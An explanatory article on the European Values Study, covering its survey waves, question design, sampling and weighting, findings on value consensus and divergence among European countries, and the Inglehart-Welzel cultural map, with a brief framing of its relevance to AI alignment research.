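# How far values are shared across countries: the European Values Study and what its findings mean for AI alignment

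## What the European Values Study asks and whom it interviews

The European Values Study (EVS) is a survey programme that has interviewed samples of Europeans since 1981 about family, work, religion, morality and politics. Its researchers run the survey about every nine years and repeat two thirds of the questions each time, so that countries can be compared with each other and with their own past. Social scientists have used the data in more than 3,200 publications, according to *EVS in a nutshell*, a page from FORS, the centre that runs the survey in Switzerland.

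More recently, researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, have turned to the same data. They need to know which values people hold and where populations differ, and the large value surveys are the main record of this. How far they can rely on these surveys depends on what the interviewers asked, whom they asked, and how a thousand or more answers were combined into one number for a country.

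### Five waves since 1981

The European Values Study grew out of the European Value Systems Study Group, an informal group of academics formed in the late 1970s. The first elections to the European Parliament were approaching, and the group wanted to know whether Europeans shared values, whether those values were changing, whether Christianity still permeated European life, and what the answers implied for European unity. According to the study's *About EVS*, the group conducted its first survey in ten countries in 1981, surveying Northern Ireland separately from Great Britain. Affiliated groups on other continents also used the questionnaire, and the pooled data eventually covered 26 nations.

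Sources differ on how many countries the EVS covered. The method report for the fifth wave (European Values Study, 2020) counts sixteen in the first wave because it includes six that followed between 1982 and 1984: Sweden, Norway, Iceland, Malta, the United States and Canada. The 1990 wave covered 29 countries, several of them newly out of communist rule, and the 1999 wave covered 33. In 2008 the EVS interviewed about 70,000 people in 46 countries and regions, or 47 with Azerbaijan, which the method report lists in brackets.

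For the fifth wave, which began in September 2017, the EVS worked with the World Values Survey (WVS), its worldwide counterpart. The European Values Study's *Full release of the EVS2017 integrated datasets*, of October 2020, had 34 countries in the main file and a 35th, Greece, in a separate file because of its particular sample. Ukraine and Latvia were added later, so the final release of May 2022, which the European Values Study's *EVS 2017* describes, has 36 countries and 59,438 respondents in the main file, or 37 countries with Greece. Interviews in Latvia continued until October 2021, although many texts date this wave 2017 to 2020.

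Some countries also drop out between waves. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Turkey, among others, took part in 2008 but not in 2017. An average for "Europe" can therefore change between two waves even if nobody has changed their mind, so a careful comparison over time uses the same countries in each wave.

### Values, attitudes and priorities

Survey researchers define a value as a broad, lasting belief about what is good or worth pursuing, such as security, equality or tradition. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something specific, such as a tax, a political party or divorce. Researchers can't observe values directly, so they ask about attitudes, beliefs and habits and infer values from the pattern of answers. For example, a respondent who disapproves of divorce, attends church weekly and thinks that a mother's job harms her children probably values tradition. The EVS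 consists largely of such indirect questions.

People who hold the same values can still disagree about what to do when those values conflict. Almost everyone wants both freedom and security, but some measures increase one and reduce the other. Whether people support such a measure depends on their value priority, which is the importance a person or population gives to one value relative to others.

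Surveys can measure importance by rating or by ranking. In a rating, the respondent scores each item separately and can give every item the top score. Ratings therefore show how strongly people feel about an item, but less about what they would give up for it. They also reflect answering habits, since some people favour the high end of any scale. In a ranking, the respondent puts the items in order. This shows priorities but not strength of feeling, so someone who cares passionately about every item and someone who cares about none of them can give the same order. Researchers can recover something like a ranking from ratings by subtracting each person's average score from each of their scores. For example, a respondent who gives security, equality and tradition 6, 5 and 4 points and another who gives them 4, 3 and 2 both end up with +1, 0 and −1.

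### Four questions and their scales

Religion comes up within the first few questions of the European Values Study's *Master Questionnaire* (2018), the online version for the fifth wave. Respondents rate each of six areas of life (work, family, friends and acquaintances, leisure time, politics, religion) as very important, quite important, not important or not at all important. They may rate all six as very important.

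The question about divorce also uses a rating scale, but a finer one. Respondents rate each act on a list, including divorce, from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified). The answer about divorce is an attitude, since it concerns a specific object. Analysts read it, together with answers about other acts on the list, as a sign of how far someone puts personal choice above inherited rules.

The EVS question about raising children is closer to a ranking. Respondents see a list of qualities that children can learn at home, starting with good manners, independence, hard work and a feeling of responsibility, and choose up to five as the most desirable. Because of this limit, the percentages for all the qualities in a country add up to at most 500, and once people use all five choices, one quality can gain only if another loses. So if fewer Swedes choose hard work than before, they may have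 replaced it with another quality without coming to dislike it.

The neighbour question is "Could you identify any that you would not like to have as neighbours?" Respondents can tick as many groups as they like from a list that includes people of a different race, heavy drinkers, immigrants or foreign workers, drug addicts and homosexuals. National teams may add Jews and Gypsies. They may also leave out Christians where Christians are the majority and Muslims where Muslims are, so some groups have no figure in some countries. A tick is a fairly blunt sign of rejection, but a blank is harder to interpret because it can mean either warmth or indifference.

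Respondents can also answer any question with "I don't know" or "I prefer not to answer". Online, these two options appear only after a respondent tries to skip the question, which presumably means fewer people choose them.

### Whom the interviewers reach

In each country, the survey aims to represent everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private household, whatever their nationality or language. This excludes people in prisons and care homes. The European Values Study's *Methodology EVS 2017* requires a random sample and repeated visits to each person selected, so that interviewers don't replace them with whoever is at home. The European Values Study's *Surveys EVS* notes that teams in the early waves could use quotas instead, interviewing available people until they had enough from each group, such as women or pensioners. All samples have been random only since 2008, so the early data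 in a trend that starts in 1981 are less reliable than the later data.

The rules for 2017 set a minimum effective sample size of 1,200 in countries with more than two million inhabitants and 1,000 in smaller ones. The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so when interviewers work through clusters of nearby addresses, each further interview adds less information and the team needs more of them. Not every country met the threshold. In the main file, samples range from 1,003 respondents in Montenegro to 5,456 in Germany, according to the country list in *EVS 2017 (ZA7500)* from GESIS, the German archive that stores the data.

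A country's sample size has little to do with its population. Iceland contributed 2,511 respondents and Russia 1,825. The design suits comparisons between countries, but pooling the raw answers into a European average would give each Icelander several hundred times the influence of each Russian. The analyst has to decide whether to count countries or people equally.

The standard interview takes place face to face and lasts about an hour. National teams translate the English master questionnaire into every language that at least 5 percent of the population speaks, and teams that share a language coordinate their versions. Six countries added questionnaires that people fill in alone, online or on paper. *The European Values Study 2017* (2020) attributes the change to falling response rates and rising costs. Latvia later added them too. The team assigned each respondent to a method. The method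 may affect the answers, since a person may tick "homosexuals" on a list of unwanted neighbours but hesitate to say it to an interviewer. The EVS method report warns users to check the mix of methods before they compare countries or waves.

### From answers to a national mean

The national mean is the average answer, or average value score, of a country's respondents. The data file stores "very important" as 1 and "not at all important" as 4, so a low mean on the religion question indicates a religious country unless the analyst reverses the scale. "I don't know" and "I prefer not to answer" are coded 8 and 9, or 88 and 99 on ten-point questions, and the analyst must remove these codes before averaging. For the questions about children's qualities and neighbours, a chosen item counts as 1 and an item left blank as 0, so the mean is the share of respondents who chose the item.

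Samples never mirror the population exactly, because some kinds of people are harder to reach or quicker to refuse. GESIS (2022) supplies a weight for each respondent that brings the sample into line with the country's adult population by age, sex, education and region. With x for a respondent's answer and w for the weight, the national mean is

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

In an invented country, people over 50 make up half of all adults but 60 percent of the sample. Their answers to the question on divorce average 5, and younger people's average 7. The unweighted mean is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8. Weighting gives each older respondent a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which raises the mean to 6.0.

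The weights adjust only for age and the three other characteristics, so an error remains if the over-50s who refuse an interview are more devout than those who agree to one. Very large weights also cause a problem because a few respondents then represent many people. In its notes on the 2008 wave, GESIS advises caution with weights outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

Chance in sampling also affects each country's mean. Suppose answers on the ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is wide but realistic. With an effective sample of 1,200, the standard error of the mean is 3/√1200, or about 0.09, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.17 points on either side of the mean. If two countries' means differ by less than about a quarter of a point, they are statistically indistinguishable, even if a league table ranks one above the other. Countries with the same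 mean can also differ widely, since a mean of 5.5 can describe a country where most people answer 5 or 6, or one where half answer 1 and half answer 10.

### The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey

Two other programmes supply much of the evidence on values in Europe, and their names are easy to confuse with that of the EVS.

| | European Values Study | World Values Survey | European Social Survey |
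|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | nearly all of Europe | worldwide | Europe, over 30 countries to date |
| Frequency | about every nine years since 1981 | about every five years since 1981 | every two years since 2002 |
| Youngest respondents | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Content | religion, family, morality, work, politics, identity | a core shared with the EVS, plus questions for a world sample | social and political attitudes, changing special topics, Schwartz portraits |

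The EVS and the WVS share many questions, according to CORS's *European Values Study*, a Swedish page on the programme, and researchers can merge their files. The merged data for 1981 to 2022 cover 113 countries and regions. Where the two surveys overlap in Europe, the EVS asks more detailed questions on some subjects. These include living standards, social security, attitudes to work, minority rights and national and European identity, according to the Policy Institute at King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026).

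The European Social Survey (ESS) is separate from the EVS. According to the World Bank's data catalogue, it aims to track changing attitudes and values in Europe, improve the methods of cross-national surveys and develop social indicators for Europe. Its most useful part for studying values is a set of 21 short portraits of people, which respondents compare with themselves. Researchers use the answers to compute scores for the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. The EVS does not include these portraits, so it cannot be the source of a claim that Europeans rank benevolence above power. Figures on how many Europeans accept divorce probably do not come from the ESS.

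### The sixth wave

The EVS is now in the middle of its sixth wave, EVS 2026, for which the first country began interviewing in December 2025. *Survey 2026* (European Values Study, 2025), a page last updated in October 2026, lists several countries as conducting interviews and many others as due to start in 2026 and 2027. The EVS and the WVS have again agreed to collect data jointly in Europe (European Values Study, 2023).

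The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline keeps the questions that form the long time series and the seven traditional domains, among them work, family, religion and national identity. It adds six areas taken from European Union policy documents: social and economic transformations, a sustainable future, cultural heritage, non-discrimination, the rule of law and the welfare state. The outline gives political reasons for the addition: Russia's invasions of Ukraine, populist movements that weaken the rule of law, and developments in the United States under the Trump administration. The founders asked whether Europeans had values in common, and the new questions shift that purpose a little by also testing how far EU citizens share values that the Union has already declared to be common.

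Survey methods are also changing. Switzerland combined interviews with online questionnaires in 2017 but will use only online questionnaires in the next wave. A change in Swiss answers between the two waves could therefore come from the new method as well as from changes in opinion.

No data from EVS 2026 have been released. In autumn 2026 the European Values Study's website still gave the span of its data as 1981 to 2020, and the King's College team expects its first British results early in 2027. For the 2017 wave, the first partial release came fifteen months after fieldwork began, and the final release came more than four and a half years after it began. That wave is still the latest available, and interviews had finished in 33 of the 36 countries in its main file before the start of 2020. With few exceptions, its data therefore predate the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of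 Ukraine.

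## What Europeans agree on and what divides them

In an early release of the 2017 data, about three quarters of respondents said that accepting a bribe is never justified. Answers about homosexuality differ widely between some countries. About 83 percent of Danes find it justifiable, but only about 1 percent of Georgians do. Whether Europeans share values therefore depends heavily on the question, and anyone who combines many questions into one score has to decide how much each should count.

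### Bribery, violence and democracy

Respondents rate bribery and political violence on the same ten-point scale as divorce, where 1 means never justified. *What are 'European values'?* (2019), a picture series by the German broadcaster DW on the first 14 countries to release data, reports that three quarters of respondents chose 1. The others did not necessarily approve, since someone who answers 2 or 3 still condemns bribery in most cases. But the figure pools all 14 countries, so the share who chose 1 could be far lower in one of them.

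Support for democracy is also high across Europe. *Can we talk about shared European values?* (Poubel) summarises a 2021 article by sociologist Olivier Galland, who used EVS data to score countries out of 10 on their attachment to democratic principles. The scores run from 7 to 9.5, with Russia lowest. Galland also measured illiberalism, using two questions on whether it is essential to democracy that civil rights protect people from government oppression and that women have the same rights as men. Respondents who reject these ideas score high. The average is 1.69 out of 10, and no country exceeds 3. Hungary (1.82) and Poland (1.30), whose governments clashed with the EU over the rule of law, both score lower than France (2.63).

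People who agree that democracy is good may still mean different things by it. *The Economist*'s Democracy Index gave Russia 3.31 out of 10, but Russians rated their country about twice as high. *A community of shared values?* (Akaliyski, Welzel and Hien, 2021) cites earlier research by Kirsch and Welzel, who found that people in autocracies often favour democracy but understand it in an authoritarian way. Agreement on an abstract word is therefore weaker evidence of a shared value than agreement on a specific act, such as taking a bribe.

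### Homosexuality, religion and neighbours

On the same scale, countries differ widely over homosexuality. *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a page on the LGBT rights website Equaldex, counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable" and from 1 to 3 as "not justifiable". It credits its figures, which date from 2017 to 2022, to the World Values Survey. The figures probably come from the joint file of the two programmes, since many of the countries took part in the EVS.

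| Country | Justifiable (8–10) | Not justifiable (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 83% | 6% |
| Iceland | 82% | 4% |
| Sweden | 80% | 8% |
| Germany | 64% | 13% |
| France | 47% | 18% |
| Slovenia | 35% | 33% |
| Italy | 35% | 22% |
| Poland | 22% | 52% |
| Russia | 6% | 71% |
| Romania | 5% | 75% |
| Bulgaria | 4% | 66% |
| Armenia | 2% | 93% |
| Georgia | 1% | 91% |

Denmark has the highest share of acceptance and Iceland the lowest share of rejection. Georgia and Armenia are at or near the other end.

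The exact percentages depend on where the analyst divides the scale. Euronews (2023) reported that 87 percent of people in Iceland, about 9 percent in Russia and 7 percent in Romania accept homosexuality. These figures are slightly higher than Equaldex's, probably because the cut-off is different. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) groups answers from 1 to 4, so a respondent who answers 4 counts as an opponent there but as undecided on Equaldex. The cut-off can also change the order of countries. Euronews names Romania as the EU member that accepts homosexuality least. On Equaldex's count, slightly fewer Bulgarians than Romanians choose 8 to 10, although more Romanians choose 1 to 3.

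Europeans are similarly divided on other questions about homosexuality. According to DW, 88 percent of people in Iceland but only 10 percent in Russia think same-sex couples can be as good parents as other couples. Countries that are relatively tolerant of homosexuality also tend to be relatively tolerant of abortion and divorce.

The main evidence on religion comes from the *Atlas of European Values* (Halman, Reeskens and colleagues, 2022), the EVS's own book of maps and charts. The share of people who call religion important in their lives is lowest in Denmark, Czechia and Estonia and highest in Georgia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Since 1990, this share has fallen in most countries but risen considerably in Bulgaria. About 70 percent of Bulgarians think a true European is a Christian, a view few Swedes share.

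People also disagree about gender roles and whom they would accept as neighbours. In DW's 14 countries, 29 percent of respondents thought men generally make better political leaders than women. More than a quarter would mind having immigrants as neighbours, and about as many would mind Muslims. Fewer objected to Jews (12 percent) or Christians (5 percent).

Some disagreements are within countries rather than between them. DW reports that slightly more than half of respondents would let governments film public places and nearly half would not, and that the split is similar in every country.

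People in different countries can also hold similar values but answer differently because their circumstances differ. According to Halman and colleagues, nine in ten Georgians want more income equality in their country, but one in two Danes do. Denmark already has one of the most equal income distributions in the world, so a Dane who wants to keep things as they are may value equality as much as a Georgian who wants change.

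### Seven domains in nineteen countries

Single questions can't show whether Europeans are becoming more alike overall, so Akaliyski and colleagues use a broader measure. They look at how far the public in each country supports the values that Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union declares common to the member states, including freedom, democracy, equality, tolerance and solidarity. They measure this support with the EVS questions that come closest to those values.

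They compare the 1990 wave with the 2017 wave in 19 EU countries that took part in both. Great Britain counts as a member because it had not yet left the EU. Ten other countries serve as a comparison: Iceland, Norway and Switzerland in the West, and Albania, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Russia and Serbia in the East.

The questions fall into seven domains. Cronbach's alpha, in the third column, indicates how strongly the answers within a domain correlate. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and researchers often look for at least 0.7.

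| Domain | What counts as support | Alpha | Support among EU countries, 1990 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal freedom | finding homosexuality, abortion and divorce justifiable | .91 | rose |
| Individual autonomy | choosing independence and imagination as qualities for children, and not obedience | .49 | rose |
| Social solidarity | concern for Europeans, the elderly, the unemployed, immigrants, and the sick and disabled | .86 | rose |
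| Ethnic tolerance | accepting neighbours who are Muslims, immigrants or of another race | .89 | no significant change |
| Civic honesty | rejecting false benefit claims, tax cheating and bribes | .75 | no significant change |
| Gender equality | denying that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | one question | rose |
| Liberal democracy | favouring democracy and rejecting a strong leader or army rule | .76 | no significant change |

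Akaliyski and colleagues convert every question to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the answer most in line with the EU's declared values. On a ten-point question, an answer x becomes (x − 1)/9 × 100, or 100 minus that number if low answers are more in line with those values, as with bribery. Each domain's score is the average of its question scores, and the overall index combines the seven domains.

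They test five hypotheses. They expect EU publics to support these values (defined as an average of at least 50 points) and to support them more in 2017 than in 1990. They expect the distance between member states to be negligible (10 points or less) and to have shrunk. They also expect EU publics to differ from those outside the Union, mainly in Eastern Europe.

### How to compute the distance between countries

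The unit of analysis for the third and fourth hypotheses is a pair of countries. If m is a country's mean score on some domain, the plainest measure of the distance between countries A and B is

d(A, B) = |m_A − m_B|.

A country with 70 points and one with 55 are 15 points apart. Nineteen countries form 171 pairs (19 × 18 / 2), and the average distance across these pairs measures how far apart the members are as a group. The members converge when this average falls and diverge when it rises.

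The main text describes the method without a formula, so it is unclear whether the overall distance is the gap between two countries' index scores or the average of their gaps on the seven domains. The two can differ. If one country leads by 20 points on personal freedom and trails by 20 on solidarity, the gaps cancel out in the index but not in the average.

Each country appears in 18 of the 171 distances, so the distances are not independent. If Romania had an unusual sample, for example, 18 distances would be distorted at once. Akaliyski and colleagues therefore use standard errors that account for both countries in each pair, which makes it harder for a change in distance to count as statistically significant.

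### Support and distance both increased

Support was already considerable in 1990, though weaker for personal freedom and individual autonomy. By 2017, all seven domains had passed 50 points, and the overall index had risen by 6.91 points. The first two hypotheses therefore hold, although the rise comes from only four of the seven domains.

The average distance between member states was 9.81 points in 1990, just under the limit for consensus. By 2017 it had grown by 2.1 points, to about 11.9, which contradicts both the consensus hypothesis and the convergence hypothesis. Distances grew significantly in three domains and shrank only on individual autonomy. (The article's summary table shows four domains against convergence, not three.) By 2017, member states were clearly divided over personal freedom, ethnic tolerance and gender equality. They were not clearly divided over civic honesty, which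 is consistent with the broad rejection of bribery in the single question about it.

Support can rise in every country while the countries grow further apart. Suppose three invented countries score 50, 60 and 70. Their mean is 60, and the average distance between them is 13.3 points. If they move to 52, 65 and 79, the mean rises to 65.3 and the average distance to 18. Every country's score has risen, but the country that started highest has gained most. According to Akaliyski and colleagues, the EU countries diverged in much the same way.

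The last hypothesis holds, with a complication. EU publics score 12.2 points higher than the Eastern non-members on the overall index of support for the EU's declared values, with much larger gaps on gender equality (31 points) and personal freedom (25.7 points). But they score 10.8 points lower than Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, three rich countries that have never joined the EU.

### The four culture zones

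The widening distances follow an old religious and political map. Akaliyski and colleagues group the EU countries into four culture zones:

- The Protestant West consists of countries with a Protestant history that were never communist.
- The Catholic West consists of countries with a Catholic history that were never communist.
- The ex-communist West consists of formerly communist countries with a Catholic or Protestant history.
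- The Orthodox East consists of countries with an Orthodox history, which among the EU members in the study means Bulgaria and Romania.

The zones refer to the religion that dominated in the past, whatever people believe today. Religion matters to fewer people in Czechia than almost anywhere else in Europe. Poland is much more religious, but the two countries belong to the same zone because both have a Catholic and a communist past. Countries in different zones can also give similar answers to a single question. For example, about 35 percent of both Slovenes and Italians find homosexuality justifiable.

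Overall support for the seven domains is highest in the Protestant West, followed by the Catholic West, the ex-communist West and the Orthodox East. The gains follow the same order. The Catholic West gained 1.66 points less than the Protestant West, and the ex-communist West gained 4.11 points less. The article's wording of this comparison is somewhat ambiguous, but this reading best fits its other figures. The Orthodox East had no significant gain.

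As a result, the Protestant West moved further away from the East. Its average distance from the ex-communist West grew by 3.83 points to 16.4, and its distance from the Orthodox East by 6.93 points to 21.0. It stayed fairly close to the Catholic West, at 9 points. The average for all pairs rose by only 2.1 points because it includes many pairs from the same zone, or from the two Western zones, and most of those distances changed little.

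Within the zones, distances shrank by 1.81 points among Protestant countries but grew by 1.6 points in the ex-communist West and by 3 points between Bulgaria and Romania.

Akaliyski and colleagues also use multidimensional scaling to draw a map that places countries with similar scores on the seven domains close together. In 1990, Bulgaria and Romania were near the ex-communist West. By 2017 they were among the Orthodox countries outside the EU, although both had joined the EU in 2007.

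### Why the leaders moved fastest

One explanation is that prosperity changes values, because people who grow up secure and educated care less about survival and more about freedom and equality. The richest countries would then change first, which fits the high scores in Scandinavia and Switzerland. But according to Akaliyski and colleagues, the gaps in living standards between East and West have narrowed considerably since the Cold War, and on a simple version of the theory the gaps in values should have narrowed too. A defender can reply that values change slowly, mainly as younger generations replace older ones, so the East's recent growth may not show up in national averages for decades.

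The EU might also have changed people's values through its laws and by promoting its principles, but there is little evidence that it has. Norwegians, Icelanders and the Swiss, who are outside the EU, score as high as Protestant populations inside it. Akaliyski and colleagues also doubt that EU rules explain people's values, since most people don't know the laws that govern them. The study can't show how joining changes a country's values, because it counts the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 as members from 1990 onwards.

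Rapid change may also have provoked a backlash. People who lived through the collapse of communism may have felt left behind and resisted the pace set by Protestant countries. This could explain slower change in the East, but Akaliyski and colleagues find no general turn against the EU's declared values there, except on ethnic tolerance.

Emigration can also affect a country's values. Bulgaria is the only country in Galland's 16-country study that became more traditional on religion. Poubel attributes this to the departure of so many young Bulgarians, which left fewer people to challenge older views.

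None of this shows that Protestantism causes support for these values. Akaliyski and colleagues point out that economic and cultural differences between European regions existed before the Reformation and may have helped cause it.

### How far the results depend on the measure

Both thresholds are a matter of choice, and the finding on consensus depends on one of them. With a limit of 10 points, the EU countries met the test for consensus in 1990 but not in 2017. With a limit of 12 they would have met it in both years, and with a limit of 9 in neither. The growth of 2.1 points is a more robust finding because it does not depend on any limit.

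The finding that all seven domains pass 50 points, the threshold for support, is weaker than it sounds, because the threshold is lenient and means something different in each domain. On ethnic tolerance, a country would reach it even if half its people named immigrants, Muslims and people of another race as unwanted neighbours. On civic honesty, a country could reach it with an average answer of 5.5, halfway between "never" and "always" justified, which few people would call support for honesty. Actual civic honesty scores in the Protestant West are much higher, close to 100.

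The overall index also gives some domains more influence than others. It correlates at .90 with both personal freedom and gender equality, but at only .41 with civic honesty and .26 with solidarity. If every domain counts equally, the ranking of countries depends largely on the domains where they differ most. A high score therefore mostly indicates liberal views on sex, family and women's work, and is a much weaker sign that people care about the unemployed or pay their taxes.

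The individual autonomy scale has an alpha of only .49, so people or countries that favour independence do not reliably favour imagination or play down obedience. Akaliyski and colleagues reply that they grouped questions by content and did not require the answers to correlate. That is reasonable, since a cost-of-living index can also combine rents and food prices that move separately. But the study's only sign of convergence is that the distances shrank on autonomy, its least coherent scale.

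In three domains (ethnic tolerance, civic honesty and gender equality), the Protestant West has almost reached the top of the scale. A country at 95 points can gain only 5 more, while one at 60 can gain 40. This limit makes divergence harder to detect, so the gaps on gender equality and ethnic tolerance may be larger than measured. Akaliyski and colleagues suspect that Protestant publics have moved on to newer causes, such as animal welfare, which these questions do not cover.

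The EVS has asked the questions on solidarity and liberal democracy only since about 1999, so the comparison for these two domains, unlike the comparison for the others, does not go back to 1990.

The results for the Orthodox East are uncertain because they rely on two countries, one of which, Bulgaria, is an exception on religion. The confidence intervals for this zone were too wide to fit on some charts. The Eastern countries outside the EU give the finding some support, since their average distance from the Protestant West is even larger, at 23 points. But they include Albania and Azerbaijan, which do not have a mainly Orthodox tradition.

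Ethnic tolerance fell by an average of 11.1 points in the ex-communist West, but the evidence for a decline across the whole zone is weak. If there were no underlying trend, chance would produce a change at least this large about 9 times in 100 (p = .09), which is more often than the usual limit of 5. The p-value is high because the countries moved so differently. Tolerance fell by 27.1 points in Czechia, 18.4 in Lithuania, 18.3 in Slovakia and 16.5 in Hungary, but rose by 15 in Slovenia. The drop in Czechia is far too large to be explained by chance in sampling. The refugee crisis of 2015 fell between the last two waves and may have contributed to the declines.

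Finally, the study uses only national means. Akaliyski and colleagues defend this by noting that answers within a country typically cluster around one peak near the mean. But in Slovenia, a third of respondents choose the three lowest answers on homosexuality and another third choose the three highest. Differences within countries need a separate analysis.

### Other studies of convergence

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about convergence, partly because they looked at different values and years. Akaliyski and colleagues discuss two studies led by van Houwelingen. The first, by van Houwelingen, Iedema and Dekker (2019), used European Social Survey data from 15 EU countries for 2002 to 2016. Countries diverged in their aversion to gay and lesbian people and in their acceptance of immigration. They converged only on Euroscepticism, which increased.

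The second study, by van Houwelingen, Akaliyski, Dekker and Iedema (2021), used EVS data on 18 EU countries from 1990 to 2017. It found that the countries diverged on individual and sexual freedom but converged on redistribution and cosmopolitan values. Support for personal freedom and redistribution increased, while support for cosmopolitan values did not.

Two earlier studies by Akaliyski, one of them with Welzel, found that EU countries had moved closer together on individual freedom and gender equality since the end of the Cold War. Their data ended around 2008, so their results may differ from the later ones because countries converged in the first two decades and diverged in the third. The results could also conflict because the studies covered different countries and used different questions.

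The studies agree most on sexual and personal freedom, where both of van Houwelingen's studies and the seven-domain study find countries moving further apart. Together, these three studies used two surveys and three sets of questions. The evidence on immigrants and ethnic minorities is mixed. Acceptance of immigration and of minority neighbours diverged, but cosmopolitan values converged, so the result seems to depend on what the researchers measure. Only one of the studies reports a trend on redistribution, towards convergence.

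Most countries have nevertheless moved in the same direction. In Galland's study, religion lost importance and trust increased everywhere except in Bulgaria, where religion became more important. The changes were smaller in the East. Halman and colleagues also find that most countries, except Bulgaria and Russia, have become more secular and put more weight on self-expression since 1990. A Polish respondent in 2017 was therefore likely to be more liberal than one in 1990, even though Poland and Sweden may have moved further apart on personal freedom.

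## How Europe compares with the rest of the world

Researchers compared how much people in 64 societies valued self-expression around 2000, and Sweden came first and Russia last. Every society surveyed in Africa, Asia and the Americas fell between the two. European societies differed less on religion and authority, and the most traditional societies were all on other continents.

These comparisons come from the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from World Values Survey and European Values Study data. The map places each country on two axes by its average scores. It has also shaped a long dispute about whether countries become more alike in their values as they grow richer.

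### How researchers draw the map

The map uses ten indicators, five for each axis. Most are single questions, and a few combine several. The table lists the answers that move a country towards the traditional end of the first axis or the survival end of the second.

| Traditional, not secular-rational | Survival, not self-expression |
|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Economic and physical security matter more than self-expression and quality of life |
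| Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | I am not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| I am very proud of my nationality | I have not signed a petition and would not sign one |
| More respect for authority would be good | You have to be very careful in dealing with people |

The national means on these indicators are correlated. For example, countries where God matters to many people also tend to have strong national pride and to reject abortion. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such correlations. With two dimensions, the model for each indicator is

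z = aF + bG + e.

Here z is a country's standardised mean on the indicator, and F and G are the country's positions on the two dimensions. The loadings a and b measure how strongly the indicator is related to each dimension, and e is the part the two dimensions don't explain. A computer calculates the loadings, but the analyst names the dimensions after seeing which indicators load heavily on each. "Self-expression" is therefore the analyst's interpretation of a pattern that includes happiness, trust and signing petitions.

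The map's two dimensions account for more than 70 percent of the differences between countries on the ten indicators, according to a page about the map from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. The map therefore leaves out up to 30 percent of the differences.

A country's position is relative to the others in the analysis. Zero is the average society, and one point is about one standard deviation. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) calculated where a society would fall if its average answer were at the midpoint of every scale. It would score −0.09 on self-expression, close to the average, but 1.48 on the secular-rational axis, higher than every surveyed society except Japan and Sweden. A score of zero on the secular-rational axis is therefore well on the traditional side of neutral.

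The published maps also have borders around culture zones, such as Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, the English-speaking countries and the Orthodox countries. These borders are less exact than the scores. The maps are hand-drawn and approximate, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page.

### Where European countries fall

Inglehart and Welzel list scores for surveys from 1999 to 2001, when Germany still counted as two societies.

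| Society | Secular-rational | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.60 | 2.22 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 2.05 |
| Ireland | −0.92 | 1.27 |
| West Germany | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Greece | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| East Germany | 1.40 | 0.48 |
| Poland | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Estonia | 1.24 | −1.14 |
| Romania | −0.25 | −1.62 |
| Russia | 1.08 | −1.86 |
| United States | −0.53 | 1.64 |
| Japan | 1.84 | 0.68 |
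| China | 1.16 | −0.61 |
| Egypt | −1.57 | −0.40 |
| Zimbabwe | −1.46 | −1.33 |

European countries cover the full world range on the self-expression axis but only about two thirds of it on the secular-rational axis, where they run from Ireland to Sweden. Worldwide, the secular-rational axis runs from Puerto Rico (−2.06) to Japan.

Communism is one reason values vary across Europe. Inglehart and Welzel calculate that forty years of communist rule raise a country's secular-rational score by about 0.7 points and lower its self-expression score by about as much. Germany roughly fits this pattern. East and West shared a language and, until 1945, a state, but the East was slightly more secular than the West and scored 0.6 points lower on self-expression.

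Europe also looks diverse because the map shows each society as one point, whatever its population. By a usual definition of Europe, 36 of the 64 societies are European, and a region with more points is more likely to include an extreme one. India, which had a billion people at the time, is a single point that averages out the differences between its regions and religions.

The scores are about 25 years old. Russia's date from soon after the financial collapse of 1998, which probably lowered its people's happiness and trust. However, the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the relative positions of countries and zones as "astoundingly stable" since the early 1980s.

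### Modernisation theory

According to modernisation theory, economic development changes people's values in a predictable direction. Inglehart and Welzel's version has two stages. In the first, countries industrialise, religion and traditional authority lose influence, and societies become more secular-rational. In the second, more people work in services and stay longer in education. They can take survival for granted and want more say over their own lives, so they value self-expression more. Both stages happen slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

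Welzel later replaced the self-expression axis with an index of emancipative values, which combine freedom of choice with equality of opportunity. The index covers personal autonomy, gender equality, tolerance of other people's private choices, and a public voice in decisions, but unlike the earlier axis it leaves out happiness and trust. He argues that people first gain the means to act freely, then come to value freedom, and then demand rights that guarantee it.

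The theory's best evidence is the link between income and self-expression. Across the 64 societies, income per head alone explains 60 percent of the differences on that axis. A country's income in 1995 also predicts its values in 2000 better than its income in 2000 does, which fits the idea that wealth acts with a delay. This comparison is fairly weak evidence about causes because countries that were rich in 1995 were mostly still rich in 2000.

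Inglehart and Welzel also tested whether they could predict values. They used earlier surveys to estimate how far each culture zone departs from what its economy would suggest, and then predicted each society's position around 2000. Their formula for the first axis is

secular-rational score = −1.046 + 0.063 × income + 0.0037 × industry + 0.017 × communism + 0.91 × zone.

Income is GDP per head in thousands of dollars, so an extra $10,000 per head adds 0.63 points. Industry is the percentage of workers in the industrial sector, and communism is the number of years under communist rule. The zone term is the same for every country in a culture zone.

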